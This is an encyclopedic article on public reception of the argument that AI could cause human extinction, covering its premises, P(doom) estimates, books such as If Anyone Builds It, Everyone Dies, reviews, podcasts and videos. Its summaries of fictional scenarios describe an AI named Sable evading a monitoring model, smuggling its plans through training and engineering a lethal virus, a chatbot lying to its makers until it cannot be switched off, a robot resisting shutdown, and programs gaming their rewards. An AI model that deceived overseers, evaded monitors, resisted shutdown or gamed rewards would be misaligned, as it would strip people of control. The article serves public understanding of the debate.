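# Public reception of the argument that AI could cause human extinction

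## The extinction argument and what it means to reach the public

Some AI researchers, and now many people outside research, believe that artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Their reasoning, known as the extinction-risk argument, concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, but nobody can yet reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend. A capable system with some other goal has reasons to gather resources and resist correction, so people could permanently lose control to it.

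In 2020 that chain of reasoning was familiar mainly to specialists and enthusiasts. It has since appeared in bestselling books, podcasts, films, news bulletins and national polls. Judging how well it has reached the public requires knowing what the argument is, because people can easily pick up the conclusion without the reasons. It also requires deciding what counts as reaching someone.

### The steps of the argument

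The argument has no official text. One of the most careful versions is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He splits the case into six premises and gives each a rough probability. *The Problem* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much blunter. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

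The least disputed part of the argument is that AI companies are aiming beyond human ability, because the people who run them say so. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, collects such statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and thought it could come as early as 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky see chatbots as "a pit stop along the way" to such systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each planned to spend between $75 billion and $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025.

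Trying to build superintelligence does not guarantee success. MIRI sees no reason for progress to halt at the human level and points to the board game Go, where programs went from losing to every human professional to beating the best of them within a year. The main objection is that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that many key inventions are still missing and that enlarging today's language models will not supply them. He also dismisses the hope, or fear, that the models will design their own successors, calling it a trope from the 1960s. His objection is also the most vulnerable to new developments, since each new ability the models gain weakens it.

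*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The problem arises because engineers write a learning procedure for a modern AI system instead of writing its goals line by line. The procedure adjusts a vast network of numbers until the outputs score well, and engineers can only partly understand how the resulting network works. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported AI developers admitting that they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them.

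An AI's makers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and get a system that has learned something else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives small examples of both from the research literature. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Others trained a program to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and left the chests shut. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced, among other things, a liking for sugar and fat that served people well enough until junk food appeared.

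Critics object that today's language models already understand human morality well enough not to take a badly worded goal literally. The philosopher David Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI argues that a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having the values being tested, much as a tiger can learn not to bite its trainer without caring about the trainer. The two sides disagree about how much a model's good answers reveal about its goals, and a single conversation with GPT-4o, which Thorstad himself calls far from the best model, cannot settle that.

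Proponents argue that a very capable system with a goal nobody intended could be deadly, rather than merely annoying like most faulty software, because certain things help with almost any goal. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, energy and computing power. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. It doesn't require the system to feel hatred or fear death. Stockfish, the leading chess program, captures pieces because captures help it win, and is indifferent to its opponent. MIRI asks readers to imagine a system acting with the same indifference in the physical world. On this view, greater intelligence would not by itself remove the indifference, because intelligence and morality are independent of each other. The overview *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies that independence, called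 the "orthogonality thesis", as an assumption behind arguments for risk from superintelligence.

The main objection here is that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower everyone. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To make the case for catastrophe, proponents must show that AI systems would find power useful, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently subduing humanity. He thinks the leading arguments establish much less. A proponent would reply that nobody knows how to give AI systems the values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank, which is the problem of alignment.

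Another question is whether humans or AI would win a conflict. MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, although physical experiments would slow them down. Humans might die as a by-product of whatever such a system was building, as crabgrass dies at a construction site. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. His argument ends with humans permanently losing power, which need not mean that everyone dies, but public discussion usually calls both outcomes "extinction".

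Critics reply that superior intelligence may not be enough to take over the world. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, notes that power takes many forms and that companies, which are more competent than any individual, have not overpowered the rest of us. In an essay on Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the law and security publication Lawfare identifies three questions the book leaves open: whether superior intelligence is enough, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because people can learn from weaker systems if those systems fail in visible and survivable ways. MIRI, however, expects the worst problems to stay hidden until a system is strong enough to act on them, which would leave one attempt to solve them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of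 how speakers reason about AI risk, found five who argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and was more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it.

### Putting a number on it

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* treats the extinction argument's success as a question of quantity: how far the systems' goals differ from ours, how much more capable they are, and how easily they could do damage. Because nobody can prove or refute the argument like a theorem, people often attach a probability to it. "P(doom)", borrowed from the notation of probability theory, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind. The term began as shorthand among readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and spread to journalists in 2023.

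The way probabilities multiply across a chain of premises surprises people. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of his six premises assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely on those terms should give the conclusion about 26%, and someone who thinks each is 60% likely should give it less than 5%. A listener can therefore consistently find every step more likely than not and still think the catastrophe improbable.

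P(doom) figures are also hard to compare. Speakers may mean extinction or only a permanent loss of control, and they may mean by 2070 or at any time. Some assume that superintelligence gets built, while others include the chance that it never does. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 to more than 10%, whereas the figure of more than 90% from MIRI's research leadership is conditional on governments not intervening forcefully. Even people who think about this professionally can misunderstand each other. During an online poll on AI Impacts' list of arguments, one participant thought an organiser was asking how many percentage points each argument added, when he wanted the probability the participant would give after hearing that argument alone.

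A member of the public who answers a pollster has had none of this practice. The number they give, or a phrase such as "fairly unlikely", is their *perceived probability*, which is only one of the things a warning might change.

### Six ways of being reached

People may have heard the argument, understood it, given its conclusion some probability, worried about it, ranked it among the important problems, or done something about it. Researchers need a separate question for each of these, and the same person can score high on some and low on others.

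Marian heard in a radio bulletin that some AI scientists think their machines might wipe people out, and her son sent her a clip from a podcast. If asked in a survey whether she had come across the idea, she would say yes without hesitating.

She does not understand the extinction argument. It doesn't depend on computers becoming conscious or resenting us, but she thinks it does. Nobody has explained to her why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might resist being shut down, and asking her to explain this would be a fair test of her understanding. She may also have mixed in a different danger. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for existential risk from AI. One is that AI makes it easier for people to develop and obtain other catastrophic technologies, which doesn't require the machines to have goals of their own. A listener thinking of that danger could agree that AI might end humanity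 without ever having heard the argument about control.

Marian, when pressed, says there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She is still very worried. That isn't irrational, since a 5% risk is large when the loss would include her grandchildren, and people routinely worry about things they think are unlikely. A person's *concern* is how worried they report being. A survey has to measure both concern and perceived probability to show that she is very worried about an outcome she thinks is unlikely.

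Then the interviewer asks which problems facing the country matter most. Marian names hospital waiting lists and the price of heating, and doesn't think of AI. An issue's place in that ranking is its *salience*. Politicians have good reason to watch salience more closely than concern, because voters worry about far more issues than they base their votes on.

She has not written to her representative or joined a group, and she would find it odd that AI might affect her vote. She did forward her son's clip to a friend. Anyone measuring action would struggle to decide whether that counts, because sharing a clip or adding a signature takes almost no effort, while going to a protest can take a day.

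Marian could thus be counted in two accurate headlines, one about how many people fear extinction from AI and another about how few think it likely. People also don't reach the six outcomes in a fixed order. Marian became worried without understanding the argument, and a clearer explanation might correct her idea of resentful computers but leave her just as worried, or even make her less so.

### The audience in 2020

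Well before 2020, people like Marian had heard warnings about AI without the reasoning behind them. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. The reasoning circulated among far fewer people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes overlapping communities that formed around existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These communities spread their ideas through web forums, student groups and career advice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* portrays a field that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. LessWrong was one of the field's main meeting places, but even there AI was a minority interest. *2020 Review Article* sorted the forum's well-rated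 posts from that year into seven topics, one of which was alignment. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a figure of about 50 people worldwide working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that by 2025 there were about 600, with another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

The best available evidence on the wider audience is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which received 2,166 valid responses from effective altruists. Their median age was 27, and 82% were 34 or younger. 71% were men, 76% described themselves only as white, and 8.7% had attended Oxford or Cambridge. Among the most committed respondents, 39% were in the United States and 21% in the United Kingdom. The survey is an imperfect stand-in for the wider audience because respondents chose to take part and many effective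 altruists cared more about poverty or animals than about AI.

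## Books that carried the argument to general readers

The effective altruists of 2020 could absorb the extinction-risk argument over years of blog posts and student meetings. A general reader may spend only a few hours on a book, but that is far longer than a news bulletin and allows time to explain the reasons as well as the conclusion. To explain those reasons, authors have to replace technical premises with things a reader can picture. They also have to decide how certain to sound, and they have differed greatly in how much certainty they express.

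### From *The Precipice* to *Obsolete*

The philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, and the science writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* that October. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Obsolete* in 2026.

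| Book | Central claim | Certainty | Main device | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Humanity can now destroy its own future, and AI is the likeliest means | 1 in 10 from AI over the next century | Comparing risks in numbers | Research, stronger international institutions, patience |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Machines learn what people reward, which often differs from what people want | No figure for extinction | Stories about researchers and their failures | Better technical methods |
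| *The Coming Wave* | AI and synthetic biology will spread faster than states can contain them | No figure; containment looks impossible but is necessary | The history of earlier technologies, told by an insider | Ten steps, from audits to treaties |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone | Near certainty | Parables and one long scenario | A worldwide halt by treaty |
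| *Obsolete* | AI companies are racing to replace people, and people can stop them | No figure in the title or blurb | Journalism about an industry and its money | Stopping the race |

Ord's one in ten estimate for AI is memorable but easy to misread, because it covers any AI catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, including ones that leave survivors. He lists it beside engineered pandemics (1 in 30), nuclear war (about 1 in 1,000) and an asteroid or comet (1 in a million), and warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The comparison is the most persuasive part, because few people know how to feel about a 10% risk, but anyone can see that it is a hundred times the figure for nuclear war. Readers may not notice that the asteroid figure draws on astronomers' counts of asteroids, whereas the AI figure is one philosopher's judgment.

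Christian describes how a program for a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course, and how software for scoring criminal defendants could not satisfy incompatible definitions of fairness at once. His readers can come to understand alignment better than many people who worry about extinction, without having to decide whether it is likely.

Suleyman's main worry is instead that AI and synthetic biology will put great destructive power into many hands, and he regards the long debate about superintelligence as a distraction. A reader could agree with all of *The Coming Wave* and still reject the extinction-risk argument. Much of the book's force comes from his career, since he helped build the technology he warns about and still sells it.

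Lovely wants readers to worry about both AI's current harms and its threat to human existence. His blurb treats "an existing harm or existential threat" as a false choice, and the word "replace" in his subtitle can refer to losing jobs or losing the planet. In September 2026 he argued in *The Guardian* that people had started losing control of AI and should shut it down. Ord, Christian and Suleyman had not called for anything so drastic, but Yudkowsky and Soares had done so a year earlier.

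### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part by part

Yudkowsky had been making the argument online for about two decades, and by 2022 he sounded as if he had given up. On April Fool's Day that year, he announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The institute then shifted from technical research to warning the public, and in 2025 it centred that work on one book, which Little, Brown published on 16 September.

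*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using something like current methods, a condition MIRI usually attaches to the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they "are not exaggerating for effect".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin by presenting intelligence as dangerous. They use a parable, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in his *Astral Codex Ten* review, about gods playing a game in which each sponsors a kind of living thing. Two million years ago, the god of the apes announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods object that apes have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god cannot see how an ape's metabolism could produce rocket fuel. Readers know that apes did reach the moon, so the parable shows them how an objection very similar to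 "how could a computer program hurt people?" turned out to be wrong.

The authors put the most work into arguing that a superintelligence would want the wrong things. They use MIRI's comparison with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who join monasteries and use contraception. To apply this to machines, they invent Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In a version they call a toy, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat delightedly all day. In a slightly more complicated version, Mink prefers artificial partners, so it kills the humans and talks to those instead. In another, it finds strings of gibberish more satisfying than any conversation. In yet another, it likes angry partners best, for no reason anyone could have guessed. As long as its makers could still switch it off, each Mink would tell them that it wanted pleasant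 chats with humans.

The funny examples make a hard point easy to remember, but readers can take the wrong lesson from an analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, the artificial sweetener, to show human tastes drifting away from what evolution selected for. A reader drew the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, arguing that overeating sugar harms health and fertility, so switching to sweetener brings people closer to evolution's "goal", and that nobody is starving because they prefer Splenda.

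The authors then argue that a machine with strange aims would leave no room for people. They say it would no more happen to build a world full of flourishing humans than humans happen to build houses containing a prime number of stones. They also respond to several hopes, including that people might be useful to the machine, trade with it, or make good pets.

The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI system that becomes much cleverer when it runs on more chips. The company that owns it, DeepAI, sets it to work on hard mathematics using every chip the company has. DeepAI has told Sable not to improve itself and uses a smaller AI to monitor its thoughts. Sable drifts into a way of thinking the smaller AI does not recognise, and decides to escape. It has no direct route to the internet, so it manipulates its own training until its plans carry over into the weaker consumer model DeepAI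 is about to release. Copies of that model find one another, steal Sable's software and rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They also recruit human helpers, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend.

Sable still needs humans to keep the power on, so it releases a virus that feels like a light cold but, a month later, gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and replace sick workers with barely supervised AI. Once Sable has enough robots and factories, it no longer needs people. It then kills them directly, or they die when waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

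A story like this can show exactly how a program would cause human extinction, which parables cannot, but readers may doubt each new twist. Alexander, who recommends the book, thinks this part fails. The technique that suddenly makes Sable so clever seems to him invented so that one AI can turn dangerous overnight. He prefers the online scenario *AI 2027*, to which he contributed, where companies gradually give AI control of the economy because it makes them money.

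The last part opens with MIRI's claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares liken optimistic AI researchers to alchemists announcing grand principles for turning lead into gold. They propose a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence. Without international monitoring, nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a limit that still allows more than $200,000 worth of hardware. Governments would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. If a state refused to comply, the others would bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades and suggest, without much detail, that people might use the time to make humans more intelligent.

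*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes much milder requests of ordinary readers, asking them to talk to people, protest and vote. It closes with C. S. Lewis's advice from 1948 that if the atomic bomb is coming, it should find us "doing sensible and human things". BJGP Life, which is read by family doctors, quotes this advice in its review of the book.

### What they left out

Older versions of MIRI's argument emphasized the *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and its abilities grow at a runaway pace. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, counts only two sentences on it in the new book. She calls the omission remarkable because she thinks the whole case depends on it.

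The authors also left probabilities out of the title, which is a conditional prediction. Alexander guesses that MIRI's own figure for AI wiping out humanity is around 95% to 99%. A defender can point out that a prediction is different from the confidence a reader should place in it, but most people who see the cover will not make that distinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable and that re-engineered humans might one day build it. A reviewer for the magazine Arc argues that they play this down because they want a broad coalition for stopping AI now. That seems sensible if the aim is to recruit people who already dislike AI, many of whom would be surprised to learn what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for in the long run.

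*Publishers Weekly* found very few opposing views in the book. The authors put many of their replies to objections in a long online supplement, which keeps the book short and quicker to read, but readers with unanswered doubts have to look for the answers there. Even so, the subheading of Transformer's review reads, in part, "shame it's such a chore to read".

### The campaign

Soares asked supporters for help months before publication. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), he explained that preorders count as first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller list, and that the list has a big effect on how many people read the book. MIRI ran a competition to design advertisements for the book. One campaign used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating".

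MIRI also collected endorsements from an unusual mix of people. The early ones came from the security expert Bruce Schneier, the retired general who had set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, a nuclear adviser to Barack Obama, and the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) also listed Whoopi Goldberg, the musician Grimes and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

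The endorsers' political range makes it hard to dismiss the book as belonging to one side, but it is weaker evidence that they believe the title. Schneier praised a readable book on "the very real risks of AI", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, wrote that the issue demands attention. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely could have written either endorsement. The actor Stephen Fry went further, saying he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it.

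Interviews probably reached far more people than the book did. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts, and with the YouTube educator Hank Green. In its year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) put the number of views in the millions and said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that they would probably never "see a dime".

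### What the critics rejected

Reviewers disagreed about whether to take the authors seriously. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible, hoped they were wrong and could see no way out. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Gareth Watkins, in the *New Statesman*, called it "not a serious book". Grace Byron's review for *The Washington Post* begins by comparing the world of AI to an arcane religion.

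Much of the hostility concerned the authors' manner and the people associated with them. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reminds readers that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired both a figure in the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business and the leader of an alleged murder cult. This kind of criticism doesn't identify a false premise in the book. Kelsey Piper had little patience with it, writing in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when a book claims that everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

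Some sceptics in the general press explained their doubts. Ian Leslie, in *The Observer*, enjoyed the book but did not believe that superintelligence was imminent, or that it would probably wipe out humanity if it came. Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that the authors had no scientific evidence for their case. Steven Levy of *Wired* found the extinction scenarios too bizarre to be true and the proposals for preventing them even less likely, but conceded that he could not be sure the authors were wrong.

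Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disagreed with part of the book's argument in *The Times Literary Supplement*. He agrees that AI could go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. But he rejects the premise that any AI smarter than people will inevitably try to eliminate them, pointing out that existing systems have shown no malice, and the premise that people could do nothing to stop it. He also thinks the Sable story depends on so many unlikely events that it is very improbable.

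The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the book, answered him in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He replied that Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference rather than malice, and that Sable does not need every step to work, since it tries many routes at once and keeps others in reserve. Both men have a point about the probabilities. Any one detailed story is very unlikely to come true, and readers who find the Sable story convincing because it is so detailed are making a mistake. But if many different stories end the same way, their combined probability could still be high. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this about the possible futures ("They all lead to the same place"), which the Sable chapters illustrate but cannot prove.

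Mowshowitz also argues that Marcus's doubts don't change the practical conclusion, because a large chance that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity is reason enough not to build it. This is persuasive, but it defends a weaker claim than the one the book makes.

Collier accepts that superintelligent AI is a serious danger but rejects the premise that humanity gets only one try. She argues that if AI improves steadily, researchers can practise on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and that the claim that failure is certain holds only if AI advances in a sudden leap. She also thinks the authors are selective with their evidence. For instance, they cite the Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage without mentioning that companies have since made such outbursts very rare.

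Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast leap. His colleague Max Harms made the case at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote Sable as an AI that cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost, to show that their argument does not require an intelligence explosion. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a great deal from earlier space missions but still get only one attempt. In a comment on Harms's piece, Collier conceded that she had worded her point about the intelligence explosion too strongly, but she still thought the story needed a radical break between the dangerous system and its predecessors.

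Harms is right that a first fatal failure would also be the last, however slowly AI improves. The same is true of a first parachute jump, yet most people survive theirs because of what others learned beforehand. To get from "one try" to "everyone dies", the authors also need to show that practice on weaker systems will not be enough. The title's confidence depends on this claim, and it is the one specialists most wanted to see defended. Harms says that Yudkowsky believes it and regards current research as insufficient rather than irrelevant.

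William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, asked for that defence directly in his answer to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, from 1% to 40%, with his own estimates towards the bottom of that range. He would try many partial measures, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He rejects the idea that only a worldwide ban would make a difference, and he fears that readers who think a ban is impossible will conclude that nothing can help. He had seen this reaction in a potential donor rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety, who assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and was annoyed to hear about something so unrealistic.

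Bensinger had thought MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told him that this was a caricature. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, but maintained that most readers of MacAskill's review would have made the same mistake. Shlegeris liked the first two parts of the book much more than he expected, but he complained that the authors had centred it on their strongest claim without justifying that claim, when weaker ones would support many of the same decisions. Bensinger answered that critics who accept the weaker claims should say so more loudly. Both men thought the danger was real, though an outsider following the quarrel could easily have missed this.

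### What a bestseller shows

The book entered *The New York Times* bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025 at number 7 in combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 in hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. It reached number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books, and number 2 in the United Kingdom. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it among the best books of the year.

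The number of copies sold is harder to establish than the book's position on bestseller lists. At one point before publication, it had around 5,000 preorders, and supporters heard that another 20,000 would take it to number one. Bestseller lists rank a book's sales in one week against those of other books. They also count months of preorders in a single week, which is why Soares asked for them. A high debut therefore partly reflects how well existing supporters organised, and many of those buyers already believed the argument.

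Sales are also a poor measure of how many people read the book or agreed with it. One buyer, an effective altruist, had looked forward to the book and hoped it would explain why experts were so worried, but in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called it vague, with "a completely abstract argument". The average Amazon rating of 4.8 out of 5 does not settle how many readers agreed either, because people who choose a book with this title, finish it and then rate it are an unusual group.

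Most people who know about the book will never read it. Alexander mentions the view that such a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", which leaves the public remembering about a paragraph. On that view, sales hardly matter, and the title may be more effective than any other sentence in the book because it fits easily into a headline.

The book continued to attract attention. Mark Huntington's review, titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), appeared in the journal *Family Medicine* almost a year after the book was published. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo ran Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* and said it would publish a sceptic's reply the next day.

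MIRI's evidence that the book changed minds is thin, and MIRI was fairly open about that. Its staff found strangers and friends more aware of the danger than before, and several members of Congress told them that the book had influenced their thinking. But the members of Congress may have been polite, and the others may have learned of the danger from other news about AI. To test whether the argument persuades people, researchers have to ask them what they believe before and after they hear it, as a study at a Harvard event about the book did. In December 2025 MIRI wrote that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments were working.

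## Podcasts, online video and film

Podcasts, online videos and films can bring the extinction-risk argument to people who would never buy a book about it. A podcast guest may have hours to explain the argument, but someone else chooses the questions. People who make videos or documentaries choose the questions and edit the answers, though they usually have less time. YouTube and TikTok recommend full recordings, or half-minute clips from them, to people who never searched for the topic.

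### Long interviews

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, made their first episode about AI, *We're All Gonna Die*, with Yudkowsky as the guest. *Full Transcript* begins with Yudkowsky hearing "the last winds start to blow, the fabric of reality start to fray". He had well over an hour to explain his views to listeners who had come for financial news. Bankless (2023) wrote that the conversation "sent us into an existential crisis".

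The hosts were new to the subject, and some of the obvious objections came up only after the first interview. They held a question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky shortly after its release, and according to the session's *Transcript*, one question was why people couldn't simply ask AIs to help solve alignment. Eight episodes after the first interview, the economist Robin Hanson appeared on Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. He and the hosts spent about an hour on AI, including Yudkowsky's assumptions and whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, before moving on to aliens. The first interview's YouTube page showed 294,537 views at some later, unrecorded date, a count that excludes people who listened elsewhere.

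Bankless also issued 100 digital collectibles based on 19 seconds of the interview, with a tenth of the proceeds going to MIRI. In the clip, Yudkowsky says that "the first powerful AI is evil, nobody knows how to make it good". Someone who heard the whole interview could work out that by "evil" he meant indifferent, but Marian would think the clip confirmed her idea about resentful computers.

A host who knows the subject can do much more with the time. Dwarkesh Patel, whose Dwarkesh Podcast is popular with people in the technology industry, argued with Yudkowsky for four hours in 2023. In the notes to the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he tells listeners in a hurry to skip to a stretch of about 70 minutes in which the two debate Patel's main reasons for thinking doom unlikely. That stretch, which begins more than two and a half hours in, is probably one of the best places to hear the objections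 answered at length.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was appearing on much broader programmes. Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* interviewed him that October in an episode titled *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?*, which, unlike the Bankless title, left the question open. Klein's podcast is mostly about politics, and many of its listeners will not have heard the objections to Yudkowsky's argument elsewhere, so it matters a great deal whether the host raises them.

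### Explainers

Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has been explaining AI alignment in videos for about ten years. In one of the best known, he imagines a robot whose owner has asked for a cup of tea. A baby is in the robot's path, and when the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot fights back because it can't make tea once it is switched off. The example explains instrumental convergence, one of the least intuitive steps in the extinction-risk argument, simply enough for a child to repeat. Miles can give a whole video to one step, which few interviewers would allow. He also chooses which objections to answer, with no interviewer to challenge weak answers.

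He made that video for Computerphile, a channel about computer science. Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) tries to work out which AI safety videos are the best value. In a comment on it, Miles reported that people had spent 773,130 hours, or about 46 million minutes, on his own channel, and he estimated another 97 million minutes for his Computerphile videos. About two thirds of his audience's time therefore came through Computerphile, which people follow for other reasons.

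Rational Animations employs a team to make polished cartoons about AI risk and related subjects. It told Abramovitch and Chen that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in their comparison combined. It had many viewers but ranked only eighth for value because the ranking took cost into account. One admirer, although he or she shows the cartoons to groups of friends, was "gobsmacked" by how much the channel had spent.

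### *AI 2027* and its video

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The story follows, roughly month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of the systems. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on to keep its lead over China, and by 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills them with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and builds a system that people can understand and control, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

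Like the Sable story, *AI 2027* makes the danger concrete, but readers may remember the year in its title and treat one possible path as certain. Its two endings help counter this by showing that the outcome depends on a human decision.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, chose the AI 2027 scenario for its first long video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025). The video came out on 9 July 2025. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and he tells the story partly with pieces on a board. Messinger and Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* says the new channel aims to "inform, entertain, and energize". 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* argues that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress.

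The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time by late December 2025. That averages about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the video. Some people will have watched to the end, but a typical view stops long before the two endings. The video had passed 10 million views by March 2026.

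Almost all of this audience came from within YouTube, and links from other sites and apps brought only 4% of the traffic. 80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers, and many of the first viewers were subscribers. YouTube then began recommending it to strangers, who were more likely to click than the first viewers had been. The team kept testing titles and thumbnails in the days after the launch, which Messinger calls crucial. A video's spread thus depends heavily on its title and thumbnail, which people judge before they have heard any of the argument.

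Praise from a celebrity seems to have mattered less. The channel's second video was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Hank Green told his followers to watch it twice, "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet". Messinger noticed no effect on its views, though many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green. People watched a larger share of this video (35%) than of the first, but it had 2.7 million views, compared with 8.9 million for the first.

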